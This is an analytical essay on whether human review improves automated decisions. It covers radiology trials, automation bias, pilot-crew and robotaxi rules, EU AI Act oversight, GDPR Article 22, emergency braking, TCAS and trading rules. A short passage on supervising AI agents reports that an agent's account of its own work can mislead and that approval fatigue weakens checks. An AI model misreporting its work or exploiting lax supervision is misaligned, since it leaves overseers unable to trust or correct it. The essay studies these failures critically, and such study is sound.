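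Showing a professional the output of an accurate machine can fail to improve their judgement, even when each has information the other lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probability estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. Judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its output did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The AI's output moved their estimates 18 per cent closer to its own, so they had not ignored it. They became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one, and the two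 effects cancelled out.

The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then learns that the AI gave it a middling score may count the same weak evidence twice. A statistical combination of the two opinions would have beaten 86 per cent of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because radiologists combine the opinions badly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

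Trials of doctors working with language models have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without one 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

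In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis showing where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it came second, against 75 per cent with ordinary reference tools. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' score with AI in either order. The procedure clearly improved the clinicians' scores, but the trial gives no evidence that adding a clinician improved on the AI's result.

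Two trials from 2026 also suggest that the form of AI help matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with AI and 65 per cent without, an adjusted gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an ordinary AI answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically clear.

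Evidence from real patients is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the embolisms the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 per cent. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. The mortality figure is somewhat reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of missed or needless diagnoses.

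### Why reviewers miss the machine's mistakes

Reviewers sometimes trust the machine too much and let its errors through, which lowers *c*, or trust it too little and overrule it when it is right, which raises *s*. Some reviewers make both mistakes.

People who check a machine can trust it too much, a problem known as automation bias. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who signs off a mammogram because the software marked nothing, and so misses a small tumour that the software also missed. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot guide during a simulated fire, although the robot had already malfunctioned and a safe route was clearly marked.

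In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true while showing them an AI's estimate. People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. But they also departed from the AI's confident answers too often, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

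People can also defer to a machine to protect themselves. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright argues that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant offends.

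Attention also fades when nothing goes wrong for a long time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Htin cites the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they understood too little of the situation to recover. In a fast-moving system, even an attentive person may have too little time to work out what is happening and take over.

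*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983): the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. The operator also has to judge whether the machine is doing the job well, even though the organisation installed it because it does the job better than a person.

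The reviewer's catch rate in the calculation is therefore not fixed. Someone who checks 100 cases a day will see two errors a day if the machine errs in 2 per cent of cases, but only one a week if it errs in 0.2 per cent. With less practice and less reason to expect an error, that person will probably catch a smaller share of them. The last row of the table keeps the catch rate at 30 per cent, so it probably overstates the benefit of review.

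### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as writing and running code, rather than producing a single output like a mammogram reading or a bail recommendation. It may ask its user to approve some of those steps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes each of these weaknesses in human checking worse. The user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue". The agent also produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anybody can read them.

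Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. An agent's account of its own work can also be misleading. Careless approval could reinforce the behaviour that a supervisor should have stopped, because AI developers often train models on human feedback.

In the calculation, a person who approves everything leaves the error rate unchanged, because they neither correct wrong answers nor spoil right ones. However, the organisation may wrongly rely on this check. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents, and employers to rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. Their paper argues for these remedies without testing them in a trial, and some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts of the work, so it does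 not establish how much the remedies would help.

### Fixed lists and misplaced blame

One popular way to divide work between people and machines is to list what each does best. Paul Fitts drew up an early list for air traffic control in 1951, rating machines better at routine, repetitive tasks and people better at improvising. Engineers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues call it a trap for policymakers, who add a person to an automated system and expect the strengths of both.

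Lists of human strengths contain some truth. For example, a driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one. But people may not keep these strengths when their job changes. A pilot who improvises well while flying by hand may do it badly after hours of watching instruments. People may also lack the information they need to use their strengths. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core. Their instruments showed that an open valve was closed, and no gauge showed whether water covered the core.

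Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. Comparing how well people and computers fly would not have revealed either problem.

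The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame for systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The captain of the USS *John S. McCain* was in a similar position.

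Htin applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver was distracted, but research on vigilance would predict distraction in people whose job is to watch a mostly reliable machine.

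Misplaced blame can make review worse. Htin points out that social workers face blame if they override a risk score and a tragedy follows, but also face blame for bias if they follow a biased score. A reviewer in that position has a reason to choose the option that is easiest to defend, even when another is more likely to be right.

### Rare failures and better-designed checks

Defenders of human review can reply that these experiments measure common errors and are likely to miss rare disasters. Suppose the machine fails disastrously in one case in 100,000, and the reviewer would catch half of those failures. A trial with 1,000 cases has a 99 per cent chance of containing none. In the worked example, review adds 38 ordinary errors per 10,000 cases and would prevent 0.05 disasters. Review would therefore do more good than harm if a disaster were more than 760 times as bad as an ordinary error.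 A fatal crash is easily that much worse than a dented bumper, but few clerical mistakes differ so widely in the harm they do.

This reply is weak because it assumes that the reviewer would catch half. If the true share is 5 per cent, a disaster has to be 7,600 times as bad as an ordinary error, and reviewers have the least practice in recognising rare failures. Some evidence does support the defenders. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a glitch caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, presumably because they had other information about the family. The radiologists also benefited from clinical history that the AI did not have. So a reviewer with separate information has a much better chance of catching a strange failure than one who looks at the same X-ray again.

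Better task design can also make people more useful. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI alone judged 73.3 per cent of statements correctly, and people who saw its estimates judged 73.5 per cent correctly. Agarwal and colleagues then let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and sent the rest to people. They predicted 75.1 per cent accuracy, and a second experiment measured 74.9. Showing people the AI's estimates for their share of the cases added almost nothing to accuracy. This sorting rule is based on measured accuracy and can change when the machine does, unlike a list of human and machine strengths. When they replaced the older GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, they estimated that people would still do better on 13.9 per cent of cases, but by so little that the best combination would barely outperform the AI alone.

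The MASAI breast-screening trial also sorted cases, using the software's risk scores to determine which scans got a second radiologist. Conti and colleagues add that the radiologists read each scan before they saw the software's marks, which should make them less likely to anchor on those marks. The trial cannot show how much of its benefit came from the sorting, the marks or the order of reading.

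In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, although the 2024 analysis had found no clear effect of explanations. Both findings come from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas to test.

An employer can estimate a reviewer's two rates by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary queue. These test cases would also give the reviewer more errors to find, which might help keep them attentive. But the test cases would reveal little about how the reviewer would respond to a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

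## Why do some laws still require a human at the controls?

Lawmakers who require a person at the controls have seldom measured whether that person improves the result. Some want to prevent accidents, others want to protect jobs, and the same law is often meant to do both. When somebody proposes dropping the requirement, a better safety record for the machine would address the concern about accidents but not the one about jobs.

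### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require at least two pilots on commercial flights in any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. American airlines must also use at least two. Long flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns sleeping.

Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, with two ideas for smaller crews. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, a possible later step, one pilot would fly the whole flight. EASA would accept either only if it was at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

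The manufacturers argue that cockpit automation is good enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, given some new equipment, procedures and training. European guidance gives this argument some support, since it already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposal would extend the time one pilot spends alone at the controls to between two and two and a half hours.

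*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the findings of an EASA-commissioned study of the cruise proposal. The study examined how a lone pilot would cope with about 25 situations, from routine radio calls to an engine failure. It drew on interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator examined fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep, while the one in an A350 simulator covered normal flight, equipment faults and medical emergencies.

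A pilot flying alone has no colleague to notice if they fall ill. In a 1971 experiment in which pilots simulated subtle incapacity, their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to detect it. Rutten et al. found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacity, and they expected pilots to reject intrusive sensors. If cabin crew checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next visit, five times as long as colleagues took in the experiment. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

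In the A320 simulator, 80 per cent of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. A second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, since many pilots in the survey described falling asleep or seeing a colleague do so.

A sleeping colleague is also slow to help. Grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes, and several pilots thought it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period during an emergency. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

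Pilots found the solo workload comfortable in normal cruise, but for some it became high when a complex fault occurred. They also had nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace this cross-checking. They also noted that the lone pilot could not leave the seat, while healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average.

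Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that solo cruise is dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of their planned systems, so nobody could assess how well those systems would support a lone pilot. Among the favourable results, crews in the A320 simulator handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in ordinary flight, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

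The second pilot is there partly in case the first one fails, so the autopilot's record in ordinary cruise can't settle whether a second pilot is still needed. Manufacturers have to match a colleague who notices when the first pilot has slumped over or is heading for the wrong airport.

Pilots' unions make a safety case that overlaps heavily with these findings. ECA, the European pilots' association, objects to taking highly qualified safety professionals off the flight deck and expects single-pilot flights to follow. Other union arguments concern jobs. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns of "automation-driven de-staffing" in the cabin, on the ramp and in the control tower. A union's interest in jobs doesn't make its safety argument wrong, and the study supports that argument on cross-checking.

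ECA also says the real aim is to stretch the legal limits on pilots' working hours. Rutten and colleagues assumed those limits would stay the same, so they expected new costs and no savings. An airline could do without the third pilot only if the rules let two pilots fly for longer. So ECA is probably right that the proposal makes commercial sense only with looser limits, which the study did not assess.

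EASA accepted the conclusion and turned to developing better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. According to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), Airbus was expected to continue its own research. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency is moving towards AI requirements for particular uses, but the two-pilot rule remains in force.

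In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, which are smaller jets. The withdrawal affected roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. Conditions attached to a smaller crew offer little protection if operators ignore them, and Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules.

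### A driver in a driverless vehicle

California's legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. Supporters wanted to protect road safety and truckers' jobs, and under the 2023 bill the requirement could not be lifted until an official report had covered both, in 2029 at the earliest. Newsom treated these as separate issues in his 2023 veto message, writing that regulators already had enough power over safety and directing the state's labour agency to work on the effects on employment.

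In Minneapolis, four council members proposed a similar rule for robotaxis in September 2026. From October 2027, it would have required a monitor with a driving licence to sit in the driver's seat and earn the minimum wage (Timar-Wilcox, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*, 2026). The sponsors cited traffic safety and the livelihoods of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers. By the final vote, supporters were defending the monitor mainly as a way to protect jobs, judging by MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). A spokesperson for Mayor Jacob Frey called the measure "a back door ban". The council passed it, but Frey vetoed it. On 15 October, an override attempt won seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

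Simple arithmetic supports Frey's description. A robotaxi working round the clock would need a monitor for 168 hours a week, or about four full-time employees. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports an estimate by the service workers' union SEIU that each driverless vehicle replaces about four jobs. A monitor in every car would therefore restore nearly all the labour the technology saves.

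A human monitor would probably add little safety to a fleet as good as Waymo's. Waymo has about one serious crash per 90 million miles, so a monitor covering 30,000 miles a year would encounter one about every 3,000 years, and might not be able to prevent it. A monitor could help more often with floods, closed lanes and police hand signals, if they were still paying attention. The case for a monitor is stronger when a company's safety record is short or secret.

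Lawmakers can define the operator's job more carefully than the Minneapolis proposal did. A proposal in the Minnesota House would have required an operator who could monitor the vehicle at all times and take manual control immediately. A bill in the Legislature paired its "human safety operator" with an advisory board on the effects on labour and small businesses, so it too addressed more than safety. The state passed no rules for driverless vehicles in 2026.

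People still drive Waymo's cars in Illinois because lawmakers have not agreed to let the cars drive themselves. NPR Illinois (2026) reports that Representative Kam Buckner introduced a bill in January to allow a pilot programme, and that sceptics raised concerns about safety, insurance and job losses. The bill was still in the House Rules Committee in mid-November, according to Shepherd. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, say in *Polling Shows Workers and Voters Strongly Oppose Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the pilot would harm middle-class jobs and endanger motorists. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* credits the union with helping to defeat bills to allow driverless vehicles in six other states this year. Where existing law assumes a driver, opponents can keep one by blocking new laws, without having to explain what the driver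 is for.

The Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act* (2026) would first allow driverless cars in Chicago's county and four others. After three years, the state's transport department could allow them everywhere in the state if the pilots had demonstrated "safety and operational readiness", though the bill gives no figure for either. But the whole act would expire on 1 January 2029, less than three years after the bill was introduced in February 2026. The House version has the same expiry date, according to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. Unless lawmakers changed one of the dates, the permission would lapse before the department could extend it to the rest of the state.

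### Oversight and appeal in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI in many medical devices, and software for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

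- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Another article of the Act tells organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, and it sets no target for how many errors overseers should catch. Under this article alone, a hospital might let software clear low-risk mammograms by itself while staff monitored its results and could switch it off. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

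Article 14 mostly doesn't cover airliners and cars, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would begin to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that developers need were not ready.

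Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face tighter conditions, which could matter if a screening programme removed the radiologist.

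The word "solely" could let a company evade the rule by paying somebody to click "approve" on every output. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. It is still unclear how much time or independent information a reviewer needs for the review to be meaningful.

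### What would end each requirement?

A rule that requires a human is easier to evaluate if it defines the person's role, gives them the means to fill it, and specifies when the requirement should end. None of these rules does all three well.

| Rule | Role of the human | Means to fill it | Date or test for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European two-pilot rule | Sets a number; training and procedures divide the work | Full controls, training and a colleague | No date; EASA asks for equal safety |
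| California truck bills (vetoed) | Watch, and take over if necessary | Controls and the right licence | No automatic end; official report in 2029 or later |
| Minneapolis ordinance (vetoed) | "Safety monitor" | Driver's seat and a driving licence | None that MPR News reports |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, monitor, override and stop | Suitable design; trained staff with authority | The Commission may take a use off the high-risk list |
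| GDPR, Article 22 | Reconsider the decision and hear the person | Authority to change the decision, according to guidance | None |

The AI Act has the most explicit test. The Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower protection overall. But removing a use also ends the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and record-keeping. A regulator who thought human oversight had become useless for some task, but wanted to keep the other safeguards, could only interpret "proportionate" oversight more loosely.

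Accuracy has little bearing on Article 22. A person refused a loan may want to be heard even if the refusal was correct, so the lack of an expiry test is easier to defend there than in a rule about crashes. A rule that protects jobs needs a different end condition, such as a fixed number of years or displaced drivers having found other work. If its sponsors present it as a safety measure, the safety evidence will no longer support it once automated driving has a good record.

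EASA first wants evidence from ordinary two-pilot flights that new airline cockpit technology is beneficial. Those flights could show whether a device detects a drowsy pilot as quickly as a colleague does, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone. Researchers would need simulator trials with many more crews to learn that, or real flights in which one pilot works alone while a second stays awake nearby.

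## What happens when a rule requires the machine?

Other laws require the machine. Some make a manufacturer install a device, some make the operator use it, and some make the operator follow its instructions. A subtler kind lets people keep working by hand but denies their work a legal protection that a machine's work receives. How much control people lose depends more on whether the rule leaves them a workable manual alternative than on how strict it sounds.

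### Brakes that act without the driver

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver brakes too little or not at all. In 2024 NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, adopted a standard that requires the system on all new cars and light trucks. It must brake at speeds up to 90 mph when it detects a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph when it detects a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must avoid pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

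Carmakers had already started fitting these brakes voluntarily, and twenty have now fulfilled a pledge to put them on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But a system could qualify by slowing the car by only 10 mph in a 25 mph test, which makes a crash milder without preventing it. Since nearly every new car already has these brakes, the mandate would mostly change how well they work.

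Large carmakers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, dated 24 November 2026, to move that deadline to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would get a further year. NHTSA says it proposed the delay because the technology has improved more slowly than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

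If the estimate of 360 lives a year is right, delaying the benefit by two years would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, provided carmakers could meet the original date with reliable automatic brakes. A more sensitive system catches more real hazards but also brakes more often when there is no hazard, and sudden braking at 70 mph can cause a rear-end crash. An ordinary car passes thousands of bridges, signs and parked vehicles for every imminent collision, so even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more false stops than real ones. NHTSA has asked the public for data on this.

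*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially confusing that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a robotaxi carries many more sensors than a family car and its operator can keep it off roads it handles badly, whereas emergency brakes have to work wherever the owner drives.

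In January 2025, carmakers' main trade group also asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The case has been on hold since that February, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins. More than two years after NHTSA adopted the mandate, no carmaker has yet had to meet it.

Even if fully implemented, this mandate would retire very little human control. The driver still steers, accelerates and brakes, and the machine steps in for a second or two when the driver has failed to act.

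### A thousand feet apart, and landing in fog

Aviation rules go further and require pilots to hand over part of the flying to an autopilot. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft once had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters are less precise in thin air. Better altimeters and autopilots let regulators halve that gap up to 41,000 feet. They did so over the North Atlantic from 1997, in Europe from January 2002 and in the United States from January 2005. The change created six extra cruising levels, so more aircraft could fly at heights where they burn less fuel.

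To use this airspace, an aircraft needs two independent systems for measuring altitude, an alarm that sounds if it strays, and an autopilot that can hold its height to within about 65 feet. Under operating procedures, the crew is to keep the automatic height-hold engaged in level cruise, except in situations such as turbulence. The pilots still select the altitude the controller assigned, compare the altimeters and watch for drift. If the height-hold fails, they tell the controller, who restores the 2,000-foot gap or sends them out of the airspace.

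Planners set a target of no more than 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from technical errors in height-keeping. By the rule of three, proving that from crash records alone would take about 1.2 billion flight hours without such an accident. Planners instead measured how far aircraft strayed from their assigned heights, and used a mathematical model to estimate how often two errors would combine to cause a collision. This approach works for altitude because small errors are common, easy to measure and closely related to collisions, a combination found in few other tasks.

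Rules similarly require automation for landing in dense fog. On an ordinary instrument approach, the pilot must see the runway or its lights by about 200 feet above the ground, or climb away. In the lowest visibility, which regulators call Category III, the pilot decides below 100 feet, and some aircraft may land with no decision height. Visibility along the runway can be as low as 75 metres. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers that distance in about one second, which is too little time to judge a landing by eye.

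Most airliners may therefore land in such conditions only on autopilot. The crew chooses the approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, and checks that the aircraft and the runway equipment are fit for it. The pilots then watch for warnings and break off the landing if something goes wrong. Some airlines' pilots are allowed to land by hand in part of this range, using a head-up display that projects guidance onto a transparent screen in front of them. Regulators accept this human operation with a machine's advice because the display supplies information the pilot cannot see outside.

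Neither mandate forces pilots to give up manual flying altogether. A crew whose autopilot has failed can fly lower, and one that can't land automatically in fog can wait for it to lift or go to another airport. As long as the plane has enough fuel to get there, no pilot has to attempt a blind landing by hand.

### Two commands over Überlingen

Airliners also carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. It sends a signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and uses the replies to estimate when each will be closest. It first alerts the crew to the other aircraft, then instructs them to climb or descend if the danger grows. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that they give opposite instructions. The United States had required TCAS in large airliners since 1993, but international rules left it unclear what a pilot should do when TCAS and the air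 traffic controller disagreed.

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the radar screen's visual conflict warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

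German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute:

1. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic.
2. Seven seconds later, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. Its crew began to do so.
3. With 36 seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was sending them down.
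4. With 29 seconds left, the controller, who couldn't see the TCAS commands, repeated the instruction to descend.
5. With 13 seconds left, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS command. The controller did not take in the message.
6. With eight seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster. It was still descending.
7. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

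Either command alone would have prevented the collision. If the Tupolev had climbed, it would have passed safely above the descending Boeing. If there had been no TCAS and the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The planes collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

Greater accuracy than a controller is only one reason to obey TCAS. The crews also needed to follow the same authority, and TCAS was the better candidate because it had fresher data than the radar screen, coordinated both aircraft, and kept working when the controller was overloaded. A pilot who overrides it may be using good judgement about their own aircraft while making the other crew's correct response dangerous.

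The investigators also blamed contradictory rules. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an extra aid. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets common standards for aviation, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS command at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall and ground-proximity warnings still take priority over TCAS. Once the crew reports the command, the controller must stop directing that aircraft's manoeuvre until the crew says the conflict is over.

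The machine therefore overrides both the pilot and the controller, but only for about half a minute and only on whether to climb or descend. The pilot usually still flies the manoeuvre by hand, although some newer Airbus aircraft can fly it on autopilot.

### Prices that only a computer could honour

The fourth kind of mandate leaves the manual method legal but gives it a lower standing. American shares trade on many markets at once, and a "trade-through" occurs when one market carries out an order at a worse price than another is displaying. Exchanges agreed in 1978 to avoid trade-throughs in exchange-listed shares. The agreement applied equally to prices available by computer and prices that needed a person on a trading floor. An electronic market whose computers responded in one second might therefore have to respect a floor price that took 15 seconds to reach.

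In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replaced that approach with Rule 611, part of *Regulation NMS* (2005). The rule required markets to have procedures designed to prevent trade-throughs, but it protected only prices that were immediately and automatically available.

Suppose a trader on the New York floor offers shares by hand at $20.00, while an electronic exchange offers them at $20.01. Another market may sell at $20.01 despite the floor's better price. If the $20.00 offer is on the electronic exchange instead, the floor ordinarily can't sell at $20.01 while that offer stands.

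An automated quotation must fill an incoming order at once, up to the full amount displayed. The system must also immediately cancel whatever it can't fill, report back to the sender and update the price. A person who wants a few seconds to think can't meet that test, so an exchange must label such a price as manual. Other markets no longer had to wait for the trading floor, though brokers still had to seek the best deal reasonably available for their clients and so could not ignore the floor's prices.

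SEC staff estimated that about one trade in 40 took place at a worse price than the best one displayed, or some 98,000 trades a day in Nasdaq shares alone. That is good evidence for a rule on price protection, but we can learn little from it about people and machines, because the rate was the same for New York Stock Exchange shares, which traded largely by hand, and Nasdaq shares, which traded largely by computer. The case for excluding manual quotations rested on the difference in speed.

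The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) shows how much trading changed after the rule. The New York exchange handled 79.1 per cent of trading in its own listed stocks in January 2005 and 25.1 per cent in October 2009. The average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in 2005 to 0.7 seconds in 2009. The percentages include trades handled by the exchange's computers, so the floor's own share had fallen further than they show.

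The exchange's falling share of trading also exaggerates how much business it lost. Total daily volume in the shares it lists rose from 2.1 billion to 5.9 billion over the same period, so the exchange's own volume fell only from about 1.7 billion shares a day to about 1.5 billion, while its rivals' volume rose from about 0.4 billion to about 4.4 billion.

Rule 611 was not the only cause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trade-Through Rule*, written before the change, found that automated trading systems already handled more than half the volume in Nasdaq shares but only a small fraction in New York shares. Inet, the largest of these systems, had about 25 per cent of the volume in Nasdaq shares and 1 per cent in New York shares. The 1978 agreement did not cover Nasdaq shares, which suggests that the old rule had helped keep business on the New York floor, and that much of it would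 have left once that protection ended, even if automated prices had not gained protection themselves.

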